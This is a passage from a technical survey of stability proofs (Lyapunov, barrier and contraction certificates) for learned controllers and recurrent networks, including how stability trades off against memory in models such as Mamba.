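| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | Wei and colleagues | Part of a box with tilt up to 17° | 8 minutes |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | Li, Zhong and colleagues | One level set, invariance only | 58 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | Wei and colleagues | Part of a box with joint angles up to about 30° | 9.5 hours |
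| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Li, Zhong and colleagues | None formally | – |

The percentages fall partly because of geometry. The largest ball that fits in a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four and 1.6% in eight. But the cart-pole, which has four dimensions, reaches only 5%, so geometry doesn't fully explain the drop.

The size of the region matters when comparing the two cart-pole results. Wei and colleagues' region has a volume of about 0.5, and Li, Zhong and colleagues' has a volume of about 306. The models also differ, and only the proof for the smaller region covers disturbances, so the verification times are not a fair comparison of the two verifiers.

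For the six-variable quadrotor, Li, Zhong and colleagues verified only that V decreases within an extremely thin band around one level set. In continuous time, a trajectory cannot leave the region inside that level set without crossing the band, so the region is forward invariant. This does not prove that the quadrotor returns to its target. The shortcut would not work for a system that moves in discrete steps, because one step could jump over the band.

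For the twelve-variable quadrotor, all of the more than one million sampled trajectories converged, although a longer gradient search often still found violations of the conditions on V. If the starts were independent and random, a million successes would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million such starts fail. That is strong evidence about random starts, but not about starts chosen by an opponent looking for failures.

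*SCORE* (2026) also relies on statistics, and it completed its procedure on a system with 500 state variables. Methods that combine neural networks with logic solvers failed on the same kind of system beyond two variables. However, the test system was linear, and an ordinary computer can check the stability of a linear system that size almost instantly by calculating its eigenvalues. The result therefore doesn't show that the sampling method can handle difficult systems with 500 variables.

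### Barrier functions: avoidance without a target

Often the aim is only to keep a system out of danger. A barrier function h is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. In discrete time, it must satisfy

h(F(s)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(s) whenever h(s) ≥ 0

for some α between 0 and 1. The safety margin h may shrink, but by no more than a fraction α per step, so it never becomes negative. No target is necessary, and the system may wander around the safe set forever.

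For a car approaching a wall, a valid barrier function h has to subtract the car's stopping distance from its distance to the wall. A car moving at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If it is 10 meters from the wall, it has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. The provably safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states without a collision.

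Every Lyapunov function V also gives a barrier function, h = ρ − V. Substituting h into the inequality with disturbances gives h(t+1) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(t) + κρ − v, which meets the barrier condition with α = κ exactly when v/κ ≤ ρ. The earlier proof that the state never leaves the region V ≤ ρ was therefore a barrier proof.

A control barrier function guarantees that at every safe state, at least one permitted command keeps the system safe. It does not certify a particular controller. A filter can then pass a learned controller's commands through unchanged, replacing only those that would violate the condition. If the command acts linearly on the system, checking this guarantee requires testing only the extreme values of the permitted commands, because one of them is always the safest.

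### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no largest value. If noise follows a normal distribution, for example, a very large shock is extremely unlikely but always possible, so no v covers every case. Suppose instead that V rises by at most v per step on average, whatever the present state. If V is never negative, then

probability that V reaches ρ within T steps ≤ (V(0) + v·T)/ρ

To prove this, we stop the process as soon as V reaches ρ, or after T steps if it hasn't by then. The average of V at that point is at most V(0) + v·T. It is also at least ρ times the probability that V reached ρ, which gives the bound.

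With V(0) = 0, v = 0.05 and ρ = 50, the probability is at most 1% over 10 steps and 10% over 100. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and is useless. If V also tends to fall by 10% per step, a standard refinement lowers the bound at 1,000 steps to 63%, but the refined bound also approaches 100% as the run gets longer.

Both the bound and the true probability of leaving the set can grow as the system runs. If every step has at least a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the state out of the set, the probability that it leaves within a million steps is at least 63%. A bound that doesn't grow with time is possible if the noise fades near the target so that V never rises on average. Then v = 0, and the probability that V ever reaches ρ is at most V(0)/ρ. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) addresses such probabilistic regions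 of attraction.

### What the proofs assume

All these proofs concern a transition map that someone has written down, and even for a pendulum this map is an approximation. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version advances in steps of 0.05 seconds and treats the speed and the pull of gravity as constant during each step. Their largest verified boxes include speeds of about 28 radians per second, at which the pendulum turns 80 degrees in a single step. The pull of gravity changes considerably over that angle, so a proof that is correct for the equations may not hold for a physical pendulum at these speeds.

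The usual reply is that robust versions of these proofs tolerate model error. Wei and colleagues treat the difference between the model and the real system as a disturbance. A proof that covers every disturbance within a known limit, which may depend on the state, also covers the real system if the model error stays within that limit. They add that the guarantee is only as strong as the limit on the error, and that finding this limit is a separate problem. For example, if a statistical method provides a limit that holds with 99% confidence, the stability guarantee also holds only with 99% confidence.

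The reply is correct, but the errors covered so far can be tiny. For the six-variable quadrotor, Wei and colleagues allow for wind that accelerates it by at most 0.003 meters per second squared. On a 2-kilogram quadrotor, that force equals the weight of about 0.6 grams. For the robot arm, whose links total 4 kilograms, the proof allows for an extra force equal to the weight of 2.5 grams. These are the limits they chose to test, so the method might handle more. But v/κ ≤ ρ implies some limit, because a larger error requires a stronger pull toward the target or a larger verified region.

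Learning the model from data does not avoid the problem. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) obtains a controller for a levitating iron ball with three state variables, and a logic solver confirms the Lyapunov conditions over a region. The check calculates the ball's motion from recorded data and a chosen set of functions, so it has the same limit as Zhang and Xu's exact sets for the two carts.

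A learned model can be stable even when the system it models is not. In *LILAD*, Jena, Li and Xie (2025) train a transformer to predict a system's next state and shrink its predictions wherever V would not fall enough, which makes the model stable by construction. They assume that the real system is also stable, with a known resting point. Suppose someone applied such a method to an unstable system, such as s(t+1) = 1.05·s(t), with V = s² and a required fall of 10% per step. The corrected model would multiply s by at most 0.949 per step. After 100 steps, it would predict a state at most about 0.5% of its original size, while the real state would have grown 131-fold.

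A limit on disturbances is also hard to establish by testing. An engineer might run 1,000 steps and take the largest disturbance observed as v. If test and deployment steps are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 steps include a larger disturbance, and a 99% chance that the next 100,000 do. A safety margin helps. With κ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and disturbances that normally add at most 0.03, V settles at or below 0.3, and a single shock of 0.23 would not push it past 0.5. But no number of tests under the old conditions can establish a limit for new conditions, such as a heavier load or stronger wind.

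The chosen target may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. They imply that F(s*) = s*, so a system placed exactly at the target must stay there. Li, Zhong and colleagues found that two earlier methods for learning controllers did not ensure this, so their convergence guarantees were invalid. A check that leaves out a neighborhood of the target can easily miss this mistake.

Some systems have no resting state. A recurrent network, for example, has to keep changing its hidden state to process text. That state can still be bounded, like Mamba's in the earlier example, but the network could not do its job if the state converged to a fixed target.

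## Contraction metrics: proving that trajectories merge

Contraction theory proves that two copies of a system approach each other, rather than a target as in a Lyapunov proof, so it also applies to systems that never come to rest. Both copies receive the same inputs but start from different states, and the proof shows that the distance between them shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. The effects of the starting state and of any single disturbance therefore fade over time. This bounds one kind of drift, the distance between a disturbed run and the same run without the disturbance, even if no trajectory is the correct one.

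### Measuring distance so that it shrinks

If two copies are a tiny gap v apart, the gap after one step is J·v, where J is the Jacobian at the current state and input. Its ordinary length may grow in this step even if the copies eventually merge. A contraction metric therefore measures length differently. It assigns a symmetric matrix M(s) to every state s and defines the length of v as √(vᵀM(s)v), so some directions can count for more than others. The system contracts at rate ρ, for some ρ below 1, if

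J(s)ᵀ·M(F(s))·J(s) ≤ ρ²·M(s)

for every state in the region and every permitted input. An inequality between matrices means that vᵀ(left side)v is at most vᵀ(right side)v for every vector v, so under this condition every tiny gap becomes at most ρ times as long. M must also stay between m and m̄ times the identity matrix, for two positive numbers m and m̄. Otherwise a gap could be small in the metric and large in reality. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trace the condition to work by Lohmiller and Slotine from 1998.

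Copies that are far apart need one more argument. Draw the shortest path between them, as measured by M, and apply the map to every point on it. The result is a path between the two next states. Every small piece of it is at most ρ times as long as before, so the whole path is too. If D(t) is the distance between the copies, then

D(t) ≤ ρ^t·D(0)

The path connecting two states has to stay inside the region where the contraction condition holds. The map F(s) = 1.5s − 0.5s³ shows what can happen otherwise. It contracts between 0.6 and 1.2, where its slope is never larger than 0.96 in size, and by symmetry between −1.2 and −0.6. A state that starts in either interval stays there. But a copy that starts at 0.8 goes to 1 and a copy that starts at −0.8 goes to −1, so they end up farther apart. The path between them crosses zero, where the map stretches gaps by a factor of 1.5. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis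 of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) attaches the same condition to computer-checked metrics, where a claim about two distant states requires a connecting path that stays in the verified region as the system runs.

Now let a disturbance move one copy by up to d at every step, measured with M. Then D(t+1) ≤ ρ·D(t) + d, which is the earlier error recursion with ρ in place of λ, so

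D(t) ≤ ρ^t·D(0) + d/(1 − ρ)

To express this in ordinary lengths, we multiply both terms by K = √(m̄/m), which grows as the metric weights different directions more unevenly.

### A matrix that stretches before it shrinks

The earlier matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has a spectral radius of 0.9 but an operator norm of 5.16. The error recursion only used the operator norm and gave a useless bound. Let M instead have 1 and 10,000 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The length of (x, y) is then √(x² + 10,000y²), which amounts to measuring y in units 100 times smaller. In these units the 5 becomes 0.05, and the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.05) and (0, 0.9) multiplies any length by at most 0.925. Every step now shrinks every gap, at the price of K = 100 in ordinary lengths:

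| Steps | True worst-case stretch | Bound from the operator norm | Bound from the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 93 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 46 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 21 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 4 × 10³⁵ | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 2 × 10⁷¹ | 0.04 |

The rise in the second column is transient growth. After t steps, the matrix's upper right entry is 5t·0.9^(t−1). The factor t dominates at first, and the entry peaks at 19.4 after 9 and 10 steps before the exponential decay takes over. A gap of 0.01 in y can therefore become a gap of 0.19 in x before it disappears. A system that fails as soon as x is off by 0.1 can thus fail before the copies merge.

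The metric also makes the bound for steady disturbances usable. Disturbing y by 0.01 at every step gives d = 1 in the new units, so the error never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.925), or about 13.4. The true error is about 5. Replacing the 10,000 in the metric with 2,500 tightens the bound to 10.3. Using 1,000,000 improves the rate to 0.9025 but raises K to 1,000. With any value below about 690, some gaps grow, so the proof fails.

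For a linear system, a suitable constant metric exists exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. Nonlinear systems are harder because J changes from step to step. Suppose a system alternates between the matrix above and its transpose, with rows (0.9, 0) and (5, 0.9). Every Jacobian then has a spectral radius of 0.9, yet the gap between two trajectories can grow 26.6-fold every two steps. Each matrix has its own contraction metric, but the two metrics need opposite weights, so no single constant metric works for both. Measuring a spectral radius below 1 at many states of a trained network therefore doesn't prove that its trajectories merge.

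### Why no target is necessary

Suppose a thermostat controls a room's temperature according to T(t+1) = 0.5·T(t) + 0.5·x(t), where the setting x(t) changes every hour. The temperature never settles, and nobody can predict it far ahead without knowing the future settings. But if two rooms start 10 degrees apart and receive the same settings, they are within 0.01 degrees of each other after ten steps, whatever those settings are. In effect, the distance between the two temperatures is a Lyapunov function that shrinks toward zero.

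If the input is constant, contraction also proves that a resting state exists. If one copy of the system starts at s(0) and another at s(1), the second is always one step ahead, so the gap between them is the size of the system's next step. This gap shrinks geometrically, so in a closed, forward invariant region the trajectory settles at a point, and all other trajectories in the region settle at the same point. The proof does not show where this point is or whether it is desirable.

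Contraction alone doesn't guarantee boundedness. In the example by Tran and colleagues, two copies merged while a push that grew with time drove both toward minus infinity. If the push on a state at zero never exceeds b, we can treat it as a disturbance, and with a constant metric the state eventually stays within about K·b/(1 − ρ) of zero.

### Conditions for recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, merging means that the hidden state ends up depending only on the inputs. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, give a sufficient condition for a slightly stronger property that also covers copies with different inputs:

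gap at step t ≤ β(initial gap, t) + γ(largest difference between inputs so far)

This is incremental input-to-state stability. It has the same form as input-to-state stability, but the gap between two copies replaces the distance from a target, and the difference between their inputs replaces the disturbance. Control engineers want this property partly because they often cannot observe a network's hidden state. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) mentions its use in designing observers, whose estimates converge to the hidden state. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) points out that without some stability guarantee of this kind, the effect of a small input change can grow with the length of the sequence, and no single bound covers all lengths.

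The basic recurrent network is s(t+1) = ψ(W·s(t) + U·x(t) + b), where ψ applies an activation function to each neuron. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) shows that the effect of the initial state fades exponentially if each update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below 1. With ReLU or tanh, an operator norm of W below 1 guarantees this contraction, but many contracting networks have a norm of 1 or more.

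Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, find weaker conditions. Subtract one copy from the other, so that the inputs cancel. A gap Δs between the states gives a gap Δz = W·Δs before the activation function and Δψ after it. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease and never have a slope above 1, so each Δψᵢ lies between 0 and Δzᵢ, and Δψᵢ·(Δzᵢ − Δψᵢ) is never negative. The method looks for a constant metric P and positive weights qᵢ such that

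ΔψᵀPΔψ − ρ²·ΔsᵀPΔs + 2·(sum of qᵢ·Δψᵢ·(Δzᵢ − Δψᵢ)) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δs and Δψ, including pairs that the network cannot produce. For pairs it can produce, the sum is never negative, so the first two terms together must be zero or less. That is contraction in the metric P. For a given ρ, the condition is a linear matrix inequality, for which standard solvers can search efficiently. But P has about 500,000 unknowns for a network of 1,000 neurons.

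Earlier conditions often used only the fact that Δψᵢ is no larger than Δzᵢ in size, which can be too little to prove that copies merge. Suppose a network has two neurons, one receiving 0.9·(x + y) and the other −0.9·(x + y), where x and y are the neurons' previous outputs. W then has an operator norm of 1.8. If x + y differs by g between two copies, one neuron's output differs by between 0 and 0.9g, and the other's by between −0.9g and 0. These differences partly cancel, so the new sum differs by at most 0.9g, and the copies merge. If the signs are ignored, the bound is 1.8g, which is too large to prove this.

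Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp, but their main theorem proves only that they are sufficient. For symmetric W in continuous time, they recover the best known contraction rates. Continuous-time results do not carry over to networks that update in discrete steps. For example, a single neuron with a feedback weight of −5 contracts in their continuous-time model, where the state decays on its own, but not in the discrete one.

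Gated networks such as LSTMs and GRUs are more difficult, because the state controls how quickly it is itself overwritten. Consider one unit with

h(t+1) = z·h(t) + (1 − z)·c

where c depends only on the input and lies between −1 and 1, and the gate z is the sigmoid of 0.7·h(t). If h starts between −1 and 1, it stays there. The slope of the map is z plus a term for the change in the gate, z′·(h − c). Bounding each factor separately gives at most 0.668 + 0.175·2 = 1.018, so the proof fails. But the gate changes fastest at h = 0, where h − c cannot exceed 1. The largest slope that can actually occur is 0.979, so the unit contracts.

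*On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) gives a sufficient condition for whole GRU networks but warns that it might be very conservative. One way to make it less conservative is to assume that the network starts inside its invariant set. The one-unit example needs this assumption, because without it the slope could reach 1.14 at h = 2. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) uses a tighter invariant set for LSTMs, then checks for each layer whether a matrix built from the resulting bounds has a spectral radius below 1.

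### Building networks that must contract

Developers can build contraction into a network, rather than test for it after training, by computing the weights with a formula that yields a contracting network for any parameter values. Gradient descent can then adjust the parameters freely. Recurrent equilibrium networks work this way, and Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, describe them as a linear system in a loop with activation functions. These networks can represent every stable linear system and approximate a very broad class of contracting nonlinear ones.

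Gokhale and colleagues derive such a formula for their continuous-time condition and test it on image classification. Their network runs until its state settles, then computes its answer from that state. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it reached 78.3% accuracy with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier equilibrium network with 172,000. The guarantee did not prevent good results on this task. But the image stays constant while the network runs, so the task does not test whether the network can remember inputs that are no longer present, an ability that fast merging harms.

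If one contracting system feeds another and receives nothing back, the combined system also contracts. For example, in the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), y feeds x with a gain of 5. The combined system can therefore have transient growth that neither part has alone. The same rule applies to stacked layers. *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) proves that a deep GRU network is incrementally stable if each layer meets the condition, and *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same for a simpler gated design.

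Feedback between the parts is much more restrictive. Let the gaps in two systems be a and b, with

a(t+1) ≤ ρ₁·a(t) + g₁·b(t)

b(t+1) ≤ ρ₂·b(t) + g₂·a(t)

Under these inequalities, both gaps shrink to zero if g₁·g₂ is below (1 − ρ₁)·(1 − ρ₂). Engineers call this a small-gain condition. With both rates at 0.9 and a gain of 5 in one direction, the gain in the other direction must be below 0.002. At 0.003, gaps in a linear system can grow by about 2% per step, but if the returning signal has the opposite sign, they shrink by about 9% per step. Neither case meets the condition, because it depends only on the size of each gain and not on its sign. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that a more general version, for a system controlled by a neural network, can also be overly conservative because it makes little use of how the parts are connected.

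Pries and Ryll's quadrotor controller uses these rules. A conventional controller stabilizes the quadrotor, and a recurrent equilibrium network adds a correction. The network's only inputs are the planned path and the difference between the measured state and the state that a model predicted from the previous step. If the model is perfect, this difference is just the outside disturbance, so the network's commands don't affect its inputs and the system is a chain. If the model is wrong, the commands do affect the difference, which closes the loop, and the guarantee also requires a limit on how strongly the network responds.

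### Metrics that a tool has proved

For most nonlinear systems, no formula gives a metric, so researchers train a neural network to produce M(s) and then verify it. Li and colleagues avoid the Jacobian, which doesn't exist at the kinks of a ReLU controller. They compare each state s with every nearby state s + δ and check that one step shrinks the gap. They first find a forward invariant set with a Lyapunov function, then train the metric on counterexamples, and finally run the verifier α,β-CROWN. The table gives the share of the invariant set in which they proved contraction:

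| System with two state variables | Learned metric | Constant metric | Time to verify the learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31% | 62 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 34% | 109 s |
| Polynomial system | 93% | 14% | 290 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 89% | None | 5.8 hours |

The verifier has to search over both s and δ, which is twice as many variables as the system has. The method also loses some of the advantage of not needing a target, because the Lyapunov function that supplies the invariant set requires one. An engineer would need another way to find that set for a system that never comes to rest.

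Some systems don't need a learned metric. Preciado certifies metrics for systems with up to three state variables and finds that constant ones suffice for a polynomial benchmark and for the smallest region of a power-grid model. The constant metrics in the table came from Lyapunov functions that Li and colleagues had already found, so a search for the best constant metric might have worked in more cases.

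The largest of these proofs concerns a quadrotor with 10 state variables. It covers a region with positions within 10 meters of the origin along each axis and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the controller and the metric together and include the verifier's bounds in the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, the proof is complete. For each part of the region, the tool bounds every entry of a 10×10 matrix and then finds the worst case within these bounds. A theorem about such matrices reduces the number of combinations of extreme values to check from about 10³⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With 30 state variables, each part would still require 2³⁰ checks, or about a billion. Training for the quadrotor took under 11 minutes on a desktop computer.

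Harapanahalli and colleagues gain some of this speed by not proving that the region is forward invariant. In their simulations, some trajectories left the region, although the controller brought them back. They can still give a full guarantee for a planned flight path if the path stays at least a distance R from the edge of the region and the quadrotor starts within R/K of the path. Their metric allows K to be as large as √50, or about 7.1. For level flight, R cannot exceed 0.39, because the tilt limit is 0.39 radians and the distance combines meters, radians and the other units without rescaling them. With K at 7.1, the quadrotor must then start within about 0.056 of the path, or 5.6 centimeters if only its position is off. The certified convergence rate is also slow, at e^(−0.1t) with t in seconds, so the bound on the ordinary distance takes about 20 seconds to fall below the initial distance.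 The simulated flights did much better than these bounds.

### Metrics that training only encourages

Other methods use the metric to improve a controller without verifying it. In *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025) train a metric by penalizing violations at sampled states. The controller's reward is 1/(1 + δᵀMδ), where δ is the gap between the robot and its planned path. They prove that an optimal controller for this reward shrinks the gap to zero if a contracting controller exists.

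A short calculation shows why. Let C be 1 minus the reward, and suppose that some controller would multiply C by at most ρ at every step from any state. Let V be the lowest achievable sum of future costs with discount factor γ. Following the contracting controller would cost at most C(1 + γρ + γ²ρ² + …), so V ≤ C/(1 − γρ). For the optimal controller, V is also equal to C plus γ times the next value of V. Combining the two gives

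next V ≤ ρ·V

so V shrinks geometrically, and C, which is never larger than V, goes to zero with it.

Reinforcement learning rarely finds the exact optimum. If the trained controller's total cost exceeds V by up to e, the same calculation adds e·(1 − γρ)/γ to the right side, and the error may stop shrinking at a level proportional to e. In practice, e is unknown. Cho and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with up to 10 state variables and on three real robots. These tests are evidence about those robots and paths, but they don't provide a certificate for a region.

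Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, modify PPO by adding a penalty for violating the contraction condition, and call the result certified. They try to derive the certificate from bounds on the networks and the robot's dynamics, over a set of states they assume is forward invariant, but the proof has a sign error. The required contraction rate α starts with a plus sign but has a minus sign in the final bound, so demanding faster contraction makes the condition easier to meet. By this rule, the system ds/dt = s would count as contracting for any α above 2, although the distance between any two of its trajectories grows like e^t.

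The experiments do not depend on that proof. A four-legged robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform. The table of simulation results lists a failure rate of 0% over 2,500 episodes, compared with 99% for ordinary PPO, but the paper's text gives 10% and 89%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, though both versions show a large improvement. The real robot stayed within a circle of radius 0.8 meters in winds of up to 9.6 meters per second that were not part of its training. When Zinage and colleagues fixed M as the identity matrix, every simulated episode failed, so the penalty helped only with a learned metric.

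## Memory, chaos and the price of stability

In a contracting system, the effects of past disturbances fade. But a fact the system has read is also a difference in its state, so the contraction that makes the system stable also makes it forget the fact. An accurate model of a highly unstable system, such as the weather, cannot contract at all.

### Why a contracting system loses a bit

Suppose a globally contracting system with contraction factor ρ < 1 reads a single bit, which puts it in one of two states a distance D apart, and then receives the same inputs in either case. After t steps, the two possible runs are at most ρ^t·D apart, so any readout with limited precision eventually gives the same answer for both. To hold the bit indefinitely, the system would need two separate sets of states that both persist under the same inputs. It has no such pair, because all its trajectories converge,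 so it can keep the bit only if its inputs supply it again.

Disturbances shorten the memory further. If they can move a one-number state by up to d at every step, the state is certain to reveal the bit only while

ρ^t·D > 2d·(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(t−1))

The left side is the gap between the two undisturbed runs, and the right side is the most that disturbances to both runs can close it. With D = 1 and d = 0.001:

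| ρ | Gap after 1,000 steps without disturbances | Steps for which the bit is safe with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 37 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 405 |
| 1 | 1 | 500 |

With a contraction factor of 0.999, the system's memory fades about 100 times as slowly as with a factor of 0.9, but a stored bit is safe for only 11 times as long because disturbances also fade more slowly. These survival times assume the worst case. Random disturbances partly cancel, so a bit usually survives longer.

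Many designers accept this compromise and put some eigenvalues just below 1. As Buehlmaier notes, the linear recurrent unit, a recurrent layer from 2023, was deliberately designed this way to give it a long memory. This leaves only a small stability margin. In the looped transformers that Buehlmaier tested, one slow channel was enough to bring the spectral radius of the whole loop close to 1.

### A memory with two resting states

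A single neuron can hold a bit forever if it contracts in two separate regions instead of everywhere. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a neuron that feeds its output back to itself. With a feedback weight of 2, it follows

x(t+1) = tanh(2·x(t) + u(t))

Without input, the neuron rests at either 0.96 or −0.96. If x is at least 0.8 and the input u is no lower than −0.5, the next x is at least tanh(1.1), which is just above 0.8. The states from 0.8 to 1 are therefore a forward invariant set, and so are those from −1 to −0.8. Noise of up to 0.5 can't change the stored sign, which Bengio and colleagues call latching. Two inputs of −2 in a row do flip it from positive to negative.

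Inside each region, the slope of the map is at most 2·(1 − 0.8²) = 0.72, so disturbances fade quickly. Copies on opposite sides don't merge, as with the earlier cubic map.

The same slopes make a latch hard to train. A small early change in the state shrinks to at most 0.72^t of its original size after t steps, which is 0.0014 after 20 steps and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 100. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal about which early input should have set the latch. Bengio and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a network stores information in stable attractors, which are states or cycles that pull in nearby trajectories. If the Jacobians are larger than 1, gradients can flow backward, but according to *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models*, the system is then locally unstable and cannot store bits reliably.

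In their experiments, training the neuron to hold a bit succeeded less often as the sequences got longer. Simulated annealing, a random search that needs no gradient, did well on all three tasks but took about ten times as much training as the other methods. Good solutions therefore existed but were hard to find. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, made them easier to find by adding units that update less often, so that a signal passes through fewer steps. On sequences of up to 100 steps, networks with more time scales made fewer errors.

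The latch also shows that a network's gradients can vanish while it still retains information. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) distinguishes vanishing gradients from forgetting and stresses the role of attractors in storing information. If gradients fade after 20 steps, the network may have no long memory, or it may have a very reliable latch.

### When a recurrent network is no more than a window

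Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, derive a striking consequence of global contraction. They call a recurrent network stable if it contracts in ordinary distance at some rate λ below 1, whatever the input. If an input can push a state at zero by at most B, then by the earlier bound a run that starts at zero stays within B/(1 − λ) of it. Now start a second copy at zero, k steps before the present, and give it only the last k inputs. The two copies are at most ε apart if

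λ^k·B/(1 − λ) ≤ ε

With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last 66 inputs are enough at λ = 0.9, and about the last 11,500 at λ = 0.999. A feed-forward network that reads a window of this length can therefore replace the recurrent one. Miller and Hardt also prove that if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, gradient descent on the full model and on the windowed one leads to nearly the same predictions.

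They also measured how enforcing stability affects performance. They trained ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs, then retrained them with a constraint that forces contraction (for LSTMs, over a block of several steps). The constraint made little or no difference on music and on labeling the words in airline queries. On word-level language modeling, the LSTM's perplexity rose from 95.7 to 113.2, while the ordinary recurrent network's fell slightly, from 146.7 to 143.5.

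Miller and Hardt consider the constrained LSTM's loss in performance illusory because the unconstrained LSTM also forgot. On real text, it brought different states closer together over blocks of about 100 words. This is reasonable evidence that long memory was not the source of its advantage. But they estimated the contraction by searching for the pair of states that contracted least, a search that can miss worse pairs, and they used only inputs from the data. The 18% increase in perplexity also does not show how much stability reduces performance in general, because their LSTM constraint is stricter than contraction requires and they did not retune the other training settings for it.

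Giving up contraction does not guarantee memory. Aicher and colleagues mention linear networks whose weight matrix W satisfies W^k = 0 for some k. If W has rows (0, 100) and (0, 0), for example, it can stretch a disturbance 100-fold in one step, but the disturbance is gone after two.

### Linear models that have to count

Many newer recurrent models, including Mamba, multiply their state by a matrix and add a vector, both of which depend only on the input. This makes them fast to train, because a computer can process all positions of a sequence in parallel. But it also limits their ability to track an exact state, such as the position of every piece after a series of chess moves.

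The simplest state-tracking task is parity, which means determining whether the number of 1s so far is odd. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear RNN with finite precision cannot solve parity for all lengths if its matrices have only positive real eigenvalues. When it reads a long run of 1s, its state either converges or grows steadily, so its output eventually stops alternating. An eigenvalue of −1 solves the problem because the model can keep its state h unchanged when it reads a 0 and replace it with 1 − h when it reads a 1, so that h switches between 0 and 1 at each 1. When Grazzi and colleagues let the factors that multiply Mamba's state range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, its accuracy on parity rose from chance to 100% on sequences several times longer than those in training.

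An eigenvalue of −1 preserves the state exactly, but it preserves errors too. If h is 0.1 instead of 0, it goes to 0.9, back to 0.1, and so on. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that all models of this type have the same weakness. Take a series of inputs that should leave everything as it was, such as swapping the same two objects twice. Over this series, the model changes its state h to A·h + b. If c₁ and c₂ represent two different arrangements and both return to themselves, then subtracting one equation from the other gives

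A·(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂

So the model cannot shrink an error that points from one arrangement toward another without also pulling the correct states together. If the arrangements are a distance of 1 apart and every repetition adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the total error reaches the halfway point after 500 repetitions, as in the last row of the earlier table.

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the greatest length at which one-layer models still had at least 90% accuracy:

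| Model | Parity | Running sum modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | not learned | not learned | not learned |
| Mamba-3 | 200 | 100 | not learned |
| Mamba with negative factors | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Network with gates set by the input only | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| tanh network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the tanh network can respond to the same error differently depending on its state, and it succeeded on every task. When Chung and colleagues added noise to its state, the error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps, as it would in a latch. The Mamba models also reduced the error, but they did so by shrinking everything, including the differences that encoded their memory. For models that failed later, the length at which noise made the arrangements indistinguishable predicted well the length at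 which accuracy collapsed.

The table shows the best of many training runs, and the tasks are tiny. Some linear models also worked on sequences far longer than those they were trained on, and with two layers the input-gated network reached 1,000 steps on the hardest task. Preserving state exactly can be good enough for short runs. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), models with exact transitions kept accuracy above 96% at 64 steps after training on 16, while models whose state gradually decays fell to between 48% and 93%.

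The tanh network's success is at odds with Miller and Hardt's conjecture that feed-forward networks can always approximate recurrent ones trained in practice. A feed-forward network would need a window covering the whole run, because a model that missed even the first of 1,000 random rearrangements of three objects could only guess among six possible orders. The conjecture may still describe the small language models Miller and Hardt tested. The tanh network is reliable, but its steps are much harder to compute in parallel.

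Another way around the conflict between stability and memory is to store information externally. A contracting network can write a bit to a file and reread it at every step, so the bit stays available as input. But the network and the file together do not contract, because two copies that start with different files may never converge. A wrong entry therefore lasts as long as a correct one, and a stability proof for the network alone does not cover such errors.

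### Measuring separation with Lyapunov exponents

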